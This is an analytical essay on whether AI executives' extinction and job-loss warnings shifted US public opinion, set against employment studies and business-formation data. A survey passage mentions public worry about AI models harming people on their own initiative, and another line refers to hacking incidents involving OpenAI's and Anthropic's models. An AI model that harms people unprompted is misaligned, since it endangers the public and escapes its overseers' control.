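Paris Marx and others have objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, as a source of harm today, or as a benefit, and then asked how worried they were about various risks.

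The extinction headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but, contrary to the objection, no less worried about immediate harms. In a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes wrote that people "consistently prioritize current threats" such as bias, misinformation and job loss. The University of Zurich quoted Gilardi as saying that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

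The experiments give Altman some support, because warnings about extinction do increase fear of extinction, at least among people who have just read one. But participants were much more worried about immediate harms, and the extinction headlines didn't create those worries. The experiments also can't show whether the added fear lasts a week, or how people react when one chief executive gives a warning and another dismisses it.

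Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, want the public to become more involved in how governments control AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they raise the opposite concern to Altman's, arguing that messages about extinction have failed to achieve this because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and see no connection to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they concluded that nearer harms, such as job loss, damaged relationships and poor mental health, raise concern more readily.

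The researchers wanted extinction warnings to rouse people, so their finding that the warnings worked less well than they hoped is fairly credible. It suggests Altman may overestimate how much talk of a 25% chance of catastrophe frightens people, and underestimate how much talk of losing half of all jobs does. The test is weaker evidence of how large these effects are, because concern measured in a message test is very different from hostility that lasts for years.

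Neither team set out to measure whether a company gains trust by promising good things, as Altman's remedy requires. A fair test would give one group his forecast of a boom in small businesses, a second group Amodei's 25% figure and a third group nothing. It would also name the speaker of each message, because the speaker might matter more than the message. In September 2026, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). People who distrust these leaders could easily take an optimistic message from them for an advertisement.

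People who use AI at least weekly are more positive about it than the general population. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 51% of them expected AI to have a good effect on society and 27% a bad one, while in the population as a whole more people expected a bad effect than a good one. Useful products may win people over where speeches don't, or people who already liked AI may use it more. Young adults in Gallup's surveys have become more hostile to AI even as they have taken it up, which suggests that use alone isn't enough to win people over.

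### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The closest thing to a nationwide experiment began on 8 September 2026, two weeks after the Senra interview, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

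The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure under which it took place, but did not call it fake. He also wrote that AI's builders sincerely think it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Osterhout (2026), in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, reported Coxon's remark that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, and that he heard the same people express fear in private. His view that AI's builders were understating their fears in public is almost the exact opposite of Altman's view that they were scaring everyone.

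Some people still called the post a marketing ploy, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer doubted that such a new employee could be so sure. Coxon had been at Anthropic for about four months, and none of his shares would have vested for another two. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

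By 15 September the post had 169 million views, and Hubinger's reply agreeing with it had 42 million. X counts views worldwide, including repeat views by the same person, so these figures don't show how many Americans read either post. Television and newspapers also carried the story to people who never saw the post. A great many people almost certainly heard a warning about extinction.

Lichtenberg compared the response to Coxon with the response to earlier resignations. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and drew about 1 million views in two days. Coxon was less senior than Leike, and his argument was not new. Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed. Several pollsters found that opinion on data centres shifted from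 an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. In the first quarter of that year, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion.

If Lichtenberg is right, Altman has the order partly backwards, because Americans had already turned against the industry over electricity and land, and their hostility gave an extinction warning its largest audience yet. Lichtenberg also drew on the "availability cascade", an idea from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. The two explanations fit together, since an audience that already distrusts a company is more likely to pass on a warning about it.

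Later polls found widespread concern about AI. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico survey of more than 2,000 adults in which about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance of advanced AI destroying humanity. About 17% were "almost certain" that it could, 48% agreed that developers should pause, and only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. In Quinnipiac's poll, released on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative but wanted developers to slow down rather than stop.

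None of those figures has a directly comparable earlier figure. Politico's two thirds is higher than the 53% from October 2025, but a "moderate" chance is a lower threshold than "likely". The title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a poll from 18 to 21 September, does suggest a recent increase in concern. In that poll 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, as did 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

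Quinnipiac did repeat one general question, asking Americans in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In March, 55% said it would, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, after the most widely seen extinction warning ever made, 53% did.

This is the best single piece of evidence against the idea that extinction talk turns people against AI, though the question isn't ideal, because a person could become terrified of superintelligence and still expect chatbots to be useful. Many people seem to think that way. In the October 2025 survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, while most of the country expected AI to destroy humanity. The 11-point rise happened before Coxon's post, in the year when bills, jobs and data centres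 became bigger issues.

Coxon's post is also not a clean test, because too much else happened around the same time. Fortune (2026) recalled the summer's hacking incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had given his own warning the day before Coxon's, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September, and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it within hours. Politicians also responded, and The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reported that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning altogether. Anyone who became more afraid that month could have been reacting to the warning itself, the hacking or the public argument among so many important people.

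### Fear and votes

Opposition to AI can be widespread without affecting how people vote. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought it likely to cause human extinction but didn't name it. One explanation for this mismatch is that people who call extinction "likely" in a survey often don't believe it the way they believe their rent will go up. Another is that they don't see anything a member of Congress could do about it.

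Neither party had a clear advantage on AI. In a Fox News poll from 17 to 20 April 2026, 51% of voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error (*Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce*, Fox News, 2026). On those figures, AI was unlikely to decide many races in the November midterm elections, except perhaps where a company wanted to build a data centre. Over the summer, the governors of Texas (a Republican) and Pennsylvania (a Democrat) moved to pause or restrict data centres, though both had welcomed the industry.

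Coxon's post got politicians talking about extinction. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", although he also said that a pause was impossible because China would not pause. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. But 75% of Americans already wanted more regulation of AI in YouGov's spring survey, five months before Coxon resigned.

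### How much the warnings explain

Pew's figures give a rough upper limit on how much recent warnings from AI leaders added to public concern. In December 2022, before the "lights out" remark, the extinction statement or the 25%, 38% of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI. If the warnings had caused the entire rise to 52%, and ChatGPT none of it, they would account for just over a quarter of the people who are now more concerned than excited. The real share is probably much smaller.

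That estimate could still be too low. It assumes that concern would have stayed at 38% without the warnings, when it might have fallen as people got used to the technology. Gallup's figures improved for two years. Pew's could have stayed level because the warnings raised concern about as much as familiarity lowered it. AI leaders had also been warning people since at least 2015, so they may have caused some of the 38%, although films about murderous machines are older than any AI company and may have contributed too.

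The answer is different for extinction alone. People don't learn from using a chatbot that AI might kill everyone, so they must get the idea elsewhere, and Hoes and Gilardi showed that reading about it makes them more worried. AI leaders surely helped make the fear respectable. But extinction is only one of many worries about AI, and usually not the most common.

Altman's claim could be closest to right about job loss, but that is also where surveys are least able to check it. Pew found that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% two years earlier, and people can come to that view for many reasons. A graduate who has sent out 200 applications may blame AI, and a pollster would record the same answer whether she heard Amodei's forecast, an employer gave AI as the reason for not hiring her, or all her friends are in the same position.

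## Job-loss forecasts and what employment data show

Altman imitated an AI builder saying that half of all jobs would disappear in the next year. Amodei, the most likely target, had forecast smaller losses over a longer period. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and raise unemployment to as much as 20%, according to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), a Chinese account of how AI leaders have softened their forecasts.

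American employers have about 160 million people on their payrolls, so half of all jobs would be 80 million. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts white-collar employment at about 31.9 million. If a fifth of those jobs were entry-level, which is only a guess, the half in Amodei's forecast would be about 3 million jobs over five years.

Amodei's unemployment figure is much closer to the caricature. The US labour force is about 170 million people, and unemployment was a little above 4% when he spoke, so a rate of 20% would put more than 25 million extra people out of work. Losing 3 million entry-level jobs would account for only a small part of that. Either he expected job losses far beyond junior office workers, or he hadn't checked whether his two figures were consistent.

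Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, predicted in 2025 that AI would replace nearly half of America's white-collar workers. Ford has since hired several hundred engineers because people with deep technical knowledge have to check what its automated tools produce.

Amodei softened his message in 2026. In May, on stage with Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, he argued that even if AI automates 90% of a person's workflow, the remaining 10% creates new demand for labour, and the person gets several times as much done. In a June essay he wrote that he had warned people so that policymakers could prepare, not because he wanted to be a prophet of doom. He seems to have changed his emphasis without withdrawing his forecast, since he still thought lasting unemployment was a risk.

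### Altman's own forecasts

Altman has also warned about job losses for years, usually without numbers. In 2023 he told The Atlantic that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop", and complained that many people working on AI pretended it would never replace anyone. In July 2025, at a Federal Reserve conference in Washington, he said that whole categories of work, such as customer support, would vanish.

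He revised this on 26 May 2026, speaking by video at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's conference. Referring to entry-level office jobs that AI had not yet eliminated, he told the bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, "I'm delighted to be wrong about this." Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He cited no employment figures. The bank was one of several large employers that had announced AI was replacing some of their jobs.

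Altman was delighted by what had happened so far. In a separate forecast, he said he did not expect "the kind of jobs apocalypse" that some AI companies talk about.

In the same conversation, he defended having raised the alarm. He said people tell him he could have spared the world a lot of "fear mongering", but that he had seen a real risk that deserved discussion and that "it still may" come about. Three months later, he made his critics' argument himself when he said the AI industry had made AI look "scary" by stressing extinction and job loss.

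Altman gave a personal reason for changing his mind. He had let an AI answer his Slack and email messages, introducing itself as "Sam's AI", but went back to writing some of the replies himself because people care about dealing with other people. In August he gave Senra a different explanation for his inbox habits, saying the products weren't good enough yet. Better models would eventually bring the job losses Altman expected if product quality is the only obstacle, but not in jobs where customers and colleagues want to deal with a human.

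### Young workers in exposed jobs

Altman's admission in May was about the group for whom the evidence of harm is strongest. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in the sample each month. They ranked occupations by exposure, an estimate of how far a language model could take over an occupation's tasks, and split them into five groups. Then they compared how employment had changed in each group since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

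Since 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the two exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 jobs for every 100 in 2022, rather than 110).

Nearly half of the 19% gap that made headlines comes from growth in less exposed work, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. Total employment in this age group fell by about 2%. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups, employment rose by about 10%. Across all ages, it rose by 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job displacement.

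The gap for young workers is still growing, though. It was 15% in the data through July 2025. It comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, since young workers in exposed jobs have become no more likely than their peers to leave or lose those jobs.

The best clue that AI is responsible comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether people hand a task over to Claude or work on it with Claude's help. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people often handed tasks over, and a one-standard-deviation increase in that kind of use was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. The economists found no such fall where people mostly used Claude as a helper, and in those occupations employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. They suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through years of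 practice, which would explain why it affects beginners first.

The jobs most exposed to AI tend to be graduate jobs, so the fall in young workers' employment may partly reflect another problem affecting young graduates, such as poor teaching during the pandemic. In the economists' main sample, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halved to 9 points. In a second sample, the adjusted difference was 6 points and could have been due to chance. But AI may hurt young graduates because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The economists also found a gap among jobs that few graduates hold, so education is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

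A bigger worry is that the pattern is much weaker in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13.2 points in the ADP sample but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. The ADP sample covers mostly larger firms, so it would largely miss young people who went to work for new small businesses. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) traces much of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration, and some of it to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The economists call their results descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

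In *Graduating Into Disruption*, the economists Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), at least two of whom are affiliated with the Census Bureau, gave each college major an AI exposure score based on the occupations its graduates usually enter. Computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering scored high, and nursing and education scored low. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reported that since ChatGPT arrived, graduates of the most exposed majors have become 5 percentage points less likely to find work initially, and their first earnings have fallen by 13%. That is about as bad as graduating into a large recession. Roughly half of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying industries, such as restaurants and shops.

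Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in pay, but the two results are compatible. They measured the base salaries of full-time staff, so a computer science graduate who waits tables would not lower the pay they recorded for programmers, whereas the Census researchers could count her. The Census researchers also found that the damage fades as graduates get further from college, though they don't yet have enough years of data to know whether people recover fully.

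### Whether the trouble began before ChatGPT

AI can't have started young workers' difficulties in exposed jobs if those difficulties began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, two economists at Google, found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began falling before then, and have fallen as sharply for senior workers as for junior ones. Google sells AI, so this result is convenient for it, but The Economist described their work alongside a study by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues, who also found that conditions for exposed workers began to deteriorate before ChatGPT.

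The Google result may be compatible with the payroll data, in which older workers in exposed jobs did well. Job advertisements reflect only a firm's search for new people, while payroll records also include its existing staff. Firms that stopped recruiting at every level would keep their experienced staff but have fewer 23-year-olds each year, because last year's 23-year-olds get older and nobody replaces them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered this explanation and replied that firms had cut hiring of young workers in exposed jobs by more than ageing alone would explain.

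They accept that the trends diverged before ChatGPT, but their longer records give a reason to doubt that this explains everything. Among young workers, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the pandemic, peaking in mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the gain, and exposed jobs were roughly back at their pre-pandemic position by November 2022. A simple correction would have ended there, but the decline continued for more than three years, even after interest rates had peaked and come down.

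This argument works well against a pandemic correction but less well against slower causes, such as remote work making it harder to train beginners. When the economists controlled for remote work, most of the gap remained. Other researchers, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, attributed much more of the gap to remote work than the economists did.

Broader measures show little sign of a crisis. The share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen slightly over three years but is still lower than in 2017, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*. The institute concluded that exposure to AI did not appear to be driving the weakness in young graduates' job market. However, an average over all graduates could easily hide trouble among programmers and accountants if nurses and teachers are finding work.

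Ramp, a financial technology company, and Revelio Labs, which analyses workforce data, tracked nearly 22,000 American businesses. Wallstreetcn reported that headcount rose by 10.2% at those spending more than $30 per employee a month on AI. This doesn't fit easily with the view that firms buy AI to cut staff. But growing firms also have more money to spend on software, so it is hard to tell whether AI helped them grow.

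### Missing jobs and lost jobs

Two nonprofits, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimated in their November 2026 report *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path, Irwin and Brown reported. It has about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with about 33.4 million on that path.

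The 1.5 million is the gap between actual white-collar employment and the level the researchers projected, not the number of people who lost their jobs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The other 800,000 or so are jobs that were included in the projection but never existed. Even the 700,000 is not a count of layoffs, because employment also falls when employers don't replace people who quit or retire. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

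The number of layoffs can differ widely from the gap between employment and its trend. Suppose an office of 100 people normally loses 10 a year and hires 12, ending the year with 102. This year 10 leave as usual but the manager hires only five, so the office ends with 95 people, seven below its trend, without laying anyone off. Another office with the same size and trend lays off 20 people and hires 22, so it has no gap. Someone watching only layoffs would worry about the second office and miss the first, where a graduate looking for work has much less chance of being hired.

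The estimated shortfall also depends heavily on which years set the trend. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, had earlier used 2015 to 2019, when employment in finance, insurance, information and professional and business services grew by a steady 1.9% a year. Extending that trend gave him a shortfall of about 3 million jobs, or 8%, by February 2026. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, he thought that even a generous discount would leave 2 million. His institute's later estimate is 1.5 million, or about 4.5%. Levanon was probably counting a different set of industries, because his numbers imply 34.5 million actual jobs, compared with 31.9 million in the later estimate. But the later estimate's longer baseline also includes the 2008 financial crisis, and a trend that includes a deep recession usually rises more slowly.

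A gap also can't show what caused it, because it reflects everything that has changed since the baseline. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom that followed the pandemic. Levanon responded to the hiring-boom explanation by pointing out that the information sector, where talk of overhiring is most common, accounted for less than a tenth of the shortfall he found, while banks, consultancies and law firms together accounted for more. He also noted that output in these industries kept growing while employment stalled, which could happen if AI were doing more of the work or if managers had found that they had too many staff.

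Layoff announcements are no better as proof, since a company cutting costs may prefer to credit AI. The report also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Though much less dramatic than the 1.5 million figure, that difference points more directly to AI.

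RAISE US prepares workers for AI, so it has a reason to find that they need preparing. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reported that it began work in June with more than $500 million for training and education, and that its partners include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Even so, the organisation's November report was fairly restrained about the cause.

### Which forecasts have failed

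| Forecast | Made in | Deadline | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: jobs will go away | 2023 | None | Too vague to fail |
| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs go | May 2025 | 2030 | Open |
| Amodei: unemployment as high as 20% | May 2025 | 2030 | Open, with no sign of it yet |
| Altman: whole categories of work vanish | July 2025 | None | Open |
| Altman: more entry-level office jobs gone by now | Before May 2026 | May 2026 | Failed, he says |
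| Altman: no "jobs apocalypse" | May 2026 | None | Open |

The only forecast that has clearly failed is Altman's own, which he may have withdrawn too readily. He said in May that the damage to entry-level jobs had not arrived, but in August Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that the gap for young workers had widened by another four points in a year. Altman never said how many jobs he had expected to go, so he could have been badly wrong about the number but right about who would suffer.

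Amodei's forecast concerns the same group and runs until 2030, but the losses would have to grow much faster for his number to prove right. If the ADP gap kept growing by about four points a year, it would reach roughly 35% by then, and that is a gap relative to other young workers, not a fall in the number of jobs. Goldman Sachs's estimate is smaller still, at a net loss of about 16,000 jobs a month to AI over the past year, according to Wallstreetcn. At that rate it would take some 16 years to lose 3 million jobs, and more than 400 years to lose the 80 million in Altman's impression.

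Neither calculation is a forecast, because AI is improving quickly and firms may only be starting to reorganise around it. The same calculation, made in early 2022 for the number of chatbot users, would have been very inaccurate. But the figures show that Amodei's forecast depends on a sharp acceleration, and that current evidence of harm to young workers does not support the prediction that half of their jobs will go.

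### Whether early warnings helped workers

Amodei said he wanted policymakers to prepare for job losses, and some preparation has begun. RAISE US is starting programmes with officials in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, and is studying corporate tax changes that would encourage employers to keep workers. Its chief executive, the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, said in November that she had "almost no confidence" in the federal government to address the problem, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026). Eighteen months after Amodei's warning, much of the practical help was coming from states, charities and employers, including the two companies whose leaders had warned of job losses.

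Students could act on a warning sooner than Congress could. In the past, they took a few years to move away from subjects with poor job prospects because they first had to see what happened to older friends. Fortune (2026) quoted a Goldman Sachs analysis suggesting that students may be switching faster this time because AI disruption is so prominent. Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* found no sign of students avoiding degrees exposed to AI, so it's unclear how many have acted on the warning.

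It's also unclear whether students should leave computer science. A student who does may avoid a 13% cut in her first earnings, but she also gives up a field where experienced people are still doing well. She may have been scared out of a good career if the early damage fades, as it has so far for the graduates in the Census Bureau's data, but she will be glad she left if firms stop training beginners altogether. Nobody could have told her in 2025 which would happen, and the forecasts about half of all entry-level jobs left out that uncertainty.

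Warnings could also have directly reduced the hiring of young people. A manager who believes that AI will soon do a junior analyst's work has a reason not to hire one now, even if AI can't do the work yet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list anticipation among the reasons AI's effects are hard to measure. Anticipation would help to explain why the Census researchers saw graduates' prospects diverge immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few employers could have reorganised their work around it. Altman did not make this argument to Senra, and it would apply to his own forecasts too. The available studies don't separate the jobs that AI has replaced from the jobs that employers left unfilled because they expected AI to replace them.

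## The promised boom in small businesses

Altman told Senra that a record boom in small businesses was about to begin. He said many people would like to run a small company, but until now it has taken "a fair amount of privilege, and luck, and resources", as quoted in ITPro's *We are about to see the greatest boom*.

Two weeks later he told Axios that he used to find the "idea guy" ridiculous, meaning a would-be founder who had a plan for a product but couldn't build it. He compared this to having a great idea for a song and just needing someone with a guitar to make it. He now thinks such people can build things themselves. He said that with Astra, anyone who wants a company has "genius-level employees in every area of expertise".

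### How one person could replace a team

Someone opening a small business used to pay a developer for the website, a freelancer for the copy, an agency for the adverts and a part-timer to answer the phone and keep the books. Duprey (2026), in *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*, points out that AI can now produce a first draft of all that work for a monthly subscription. It can also draft contracts, though the owner still bears the loss if a contract is bad.

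The saving matters most for businesses that were once too small to be worth starting. A company has to earn enough to pay the specialists it needs, so one that needs fewer can survive on fewer sales. Analysts at the trading firm Citadel Securities made this argument in a July research note, which PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026) summarises.

Altman gave Axios the example of a man who had used an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to write software for one task in a very small part of one industry, and had sold it to 50 people for about $500 a month. If each pays that, he takes in about $300,000 a year. Altman said hiring engineers would have cost millions. At $2 million, the man would have needed almost seven years of sales to recover the cost.

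But his 50 customers can buy the same model. If he can produce the program without engineers, so can they, and so can a rival who will charge $50. Cheap tools lower prices as well as costs, so lasting profits should go to founders who have something AI doesn't supply, such as knowledge of a trade or customers who trust them. Altman made a similar point in June 2025, when he told young founders in San Francisco that about half the room was probably working on the same five ideas, and that it is hard to build anything "defensible" that way, according to The Singju Post's transcript.

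Customers are also hard to find. AI can write an advert, but competitors can use it to send out more adverts too, and Altman thinks buyers are slow to leave the companies they know. AI also does little to lower the cost of a shop lease, an oven or a van.

OpenAI would profit from a boom even if many of these founders didn't, because a business that never hires anyone still pays for its software every month, as Duprey notes. The founders would also depend on a supplier that might become a competitor. When the San Francisco audience asked how to start a company that OpenAI wouldn't crush, Altman replied, "We don't want to run you over," and advised them not to build another chat assistant, which he called a small part of the opportunity. But at the time he compared an AI agent to a very junior employee. By September 2026 he was offering Astra as expert staff for a whole company, so OpenAI's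 share of the opportunity has grown.

Competition between AI companies gives founders some protection if they can switch providers. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, warns them against committing to a single provider too early.

### New businesses and new employers

Americans applied to start more than 3 million businesses in the first half of 2026, the most for any January to June in Census Bureau data going back to 2005, Axios reported. The bureau counts applications for an Employer Identification Number, a tax number that a company needs to run a payroll and that many people working alone get to open a business bank account. The count therefore includes side jobs and planned businesses that never open, and leaves out sole traders who never apply for a number.

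The latest monthly total, for October 2026, was the seventh in a row above 500,000, according to Duprey. Far fewer applicants are likely to hire anyone. The Census Bureau uses a model to identify "high-propensity" applications, those most likely to lead to a business with a payroll. The table's figure for these applications comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026), and its other figures come from Duprey.

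| Type of application | Month | Number | Share of that month's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | October 2026 | 501,609 | 100% |
| High-propensity | June 2026 | 149,714 | 28% |
| Planning to pay wages | October 2026 | 34,131 | 6.8% |
| Projected to become employers within a year | October 2026 | 27,867 | 5.6% |

That last share has averaged 10.2% since 2005, according to the comparison site Finder. Applications can now jump while the number of projected employers barely moves. In July, applications rose by 8.1%, or about 43,000, while projected employers rose by 0.7%, or about 200, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. Much of what Altman described was one-person businesses, so this doesn't refute him, but it does mean that the boom will create few jobs for anyone except the founders.

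Whether likely employers have increased depends on the starting date. Retail Insider's *U.S. Business Applications Most Likely to Hire Reach 1.72 Million* (2026) puts high-propensity applications in the year to June about 31% above their 2019 level, using an analysis by a company that sells digital signs to shops. The economist Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, compared March 2026 with October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. For a sector with middling exposure to AI, his estimates imply about 13% fewer high-propensity applications and 28% fewer from people planning to pay wages. So the growth in likely employers seems to have come during the pandemic and partly reversed since. (The U.S. Census Bureau redefined "high-propensity" in 2026 and revised the whole series, so older published figures may not match these.)

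### Whether AI caused the rise

The boom began in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Americans filed an average of 292,344 business applications a month in 2018 and 2019, by Duprey's figures, and about 419,000 in October 2022, by the sum of Gallacher's sector totals. About three fifths of the rise to October 2026 had therefore happened before ChatGPT's release. For the rise to the July 2026 peak, the share is a little under half. AI can't have started the boom, as The Next Web pointed out, but it could have prolonged it.

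The later rise didn't come soon after ChatGPT's release either. Duprey puts applications in January 2025 at 385,555, fewer than just before the release. By that September they had reached 513,819. AI may have become useful enough to founders only in 2025, which is plausible because it got much better at writing software. But many other things also changed that year, and Duprey calls AI the most likely reason without testing other explanations.

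Gallacher's comparison of industries is a better test. If AI is responsible, applications should have grown fastest where AI can do most of the work. Between October 2022 and March 2026, they rose by 46% in professional services and fell by 10% in transport and warehousing. Across 19 sectors, each extra point on his AI exposure index was associated with about 15 percentage points more growth, and the link has persisted since May 2024. But applications in finance, the most exposed sector, rose by only 7%. When he divided the economy into 83 industries and gave each equal weight, the relationship almost disappeared, though it returned when he gave larger industries more weight. Much of the work that AI can do can also be done from home, so the spread of remote work may explain part of the pattern. Gallacher says he can't rule out such causes.

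*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) measures exposure by what people ask Claude to do. After ChatGPT's release, highly exposed industries had 20% more start-ups than less exposed ones. The new firms were about a quarter smaller, but there were enough of them that their total employment rose 7% relative to other industries. That offsets some of the weakness in white-collar hiring at established companies. This relative gain is compatible with the fall Gallacher found in applications from people planning to pay wages, because one industry can do better than another while both decline.

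*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar but modest effect in China. The study mapped more than 12 million firms registered between 2021 and 2024 onto cells of about five square kilometres. Within each city, it compared cells where someone had filed an AI patent in the 2010s with cells where nobody had, assuming that people near AI expertise would adopt the new tools sooner. After ChatGPT's release, the cells with AI patents each gained about five more new firms per quarter than the cells without. That adds up to about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6% of all new firms in the country.

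The whole gain came from small firms, and a larger share of founders were starting a company for the first time. Fewer people started large firms, or firms in construction and manufacturing. The method would miss any boost that AI gave to every neighbourhood equally, and it would exaggerate the effect if founders merely registered in one neighbourhood instead of another. The data also end in 2024, before the models that Altman was praising. Still, the 6% increase is useful, but far short of the greatest boom ever.

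AI may not have reached enough small businesses to have a larger effect. According to ITPro, an OpenAI survey found that eight in ten small businesses in Britain use AI in daily operations. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, used a nationally representative Census Bureau survey and found that only 18% of American firms used AI for anything between November 2025 and January 2026, with large firms using it most. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, but OpenAI, unlike the Census Bureau, also has a commercial interest in reporting high use.

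### What happens after the launch

Product Hunt is a website where people launch new software and other digital products, so it captures many attempts that never become registered companies. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) covers 160,143 launches there. The number of launches rose by 40% in 2023, and by 2025 solo launches had grown nearly 90% more than team launches.

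Few of these solo products received an update on Product Hunt within a year, and the share that did fell from 4.9% before ChatGPT to 3% afterwards. At those rates, if solo launches doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, the number of products with an update would rise only from 49 to 60, while the number without one would rise from 951 to 1,940. Teams also increased their share of the site's daily top ten, from 50% to 53%. Some founders may have improved their products without posting an update, but the figures suggest that AI has helped people launch products much more than it has helped them keep working on them.

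*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI improves existing businesses, in an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya recruited through Facebook adverts. Their businesses included poultry farms, fast-food joints and computer shops, and the typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. The researchers randomly chose some owners to receive a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, which answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The others received a standard business guide. Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed everyone four times about revenue and profit.

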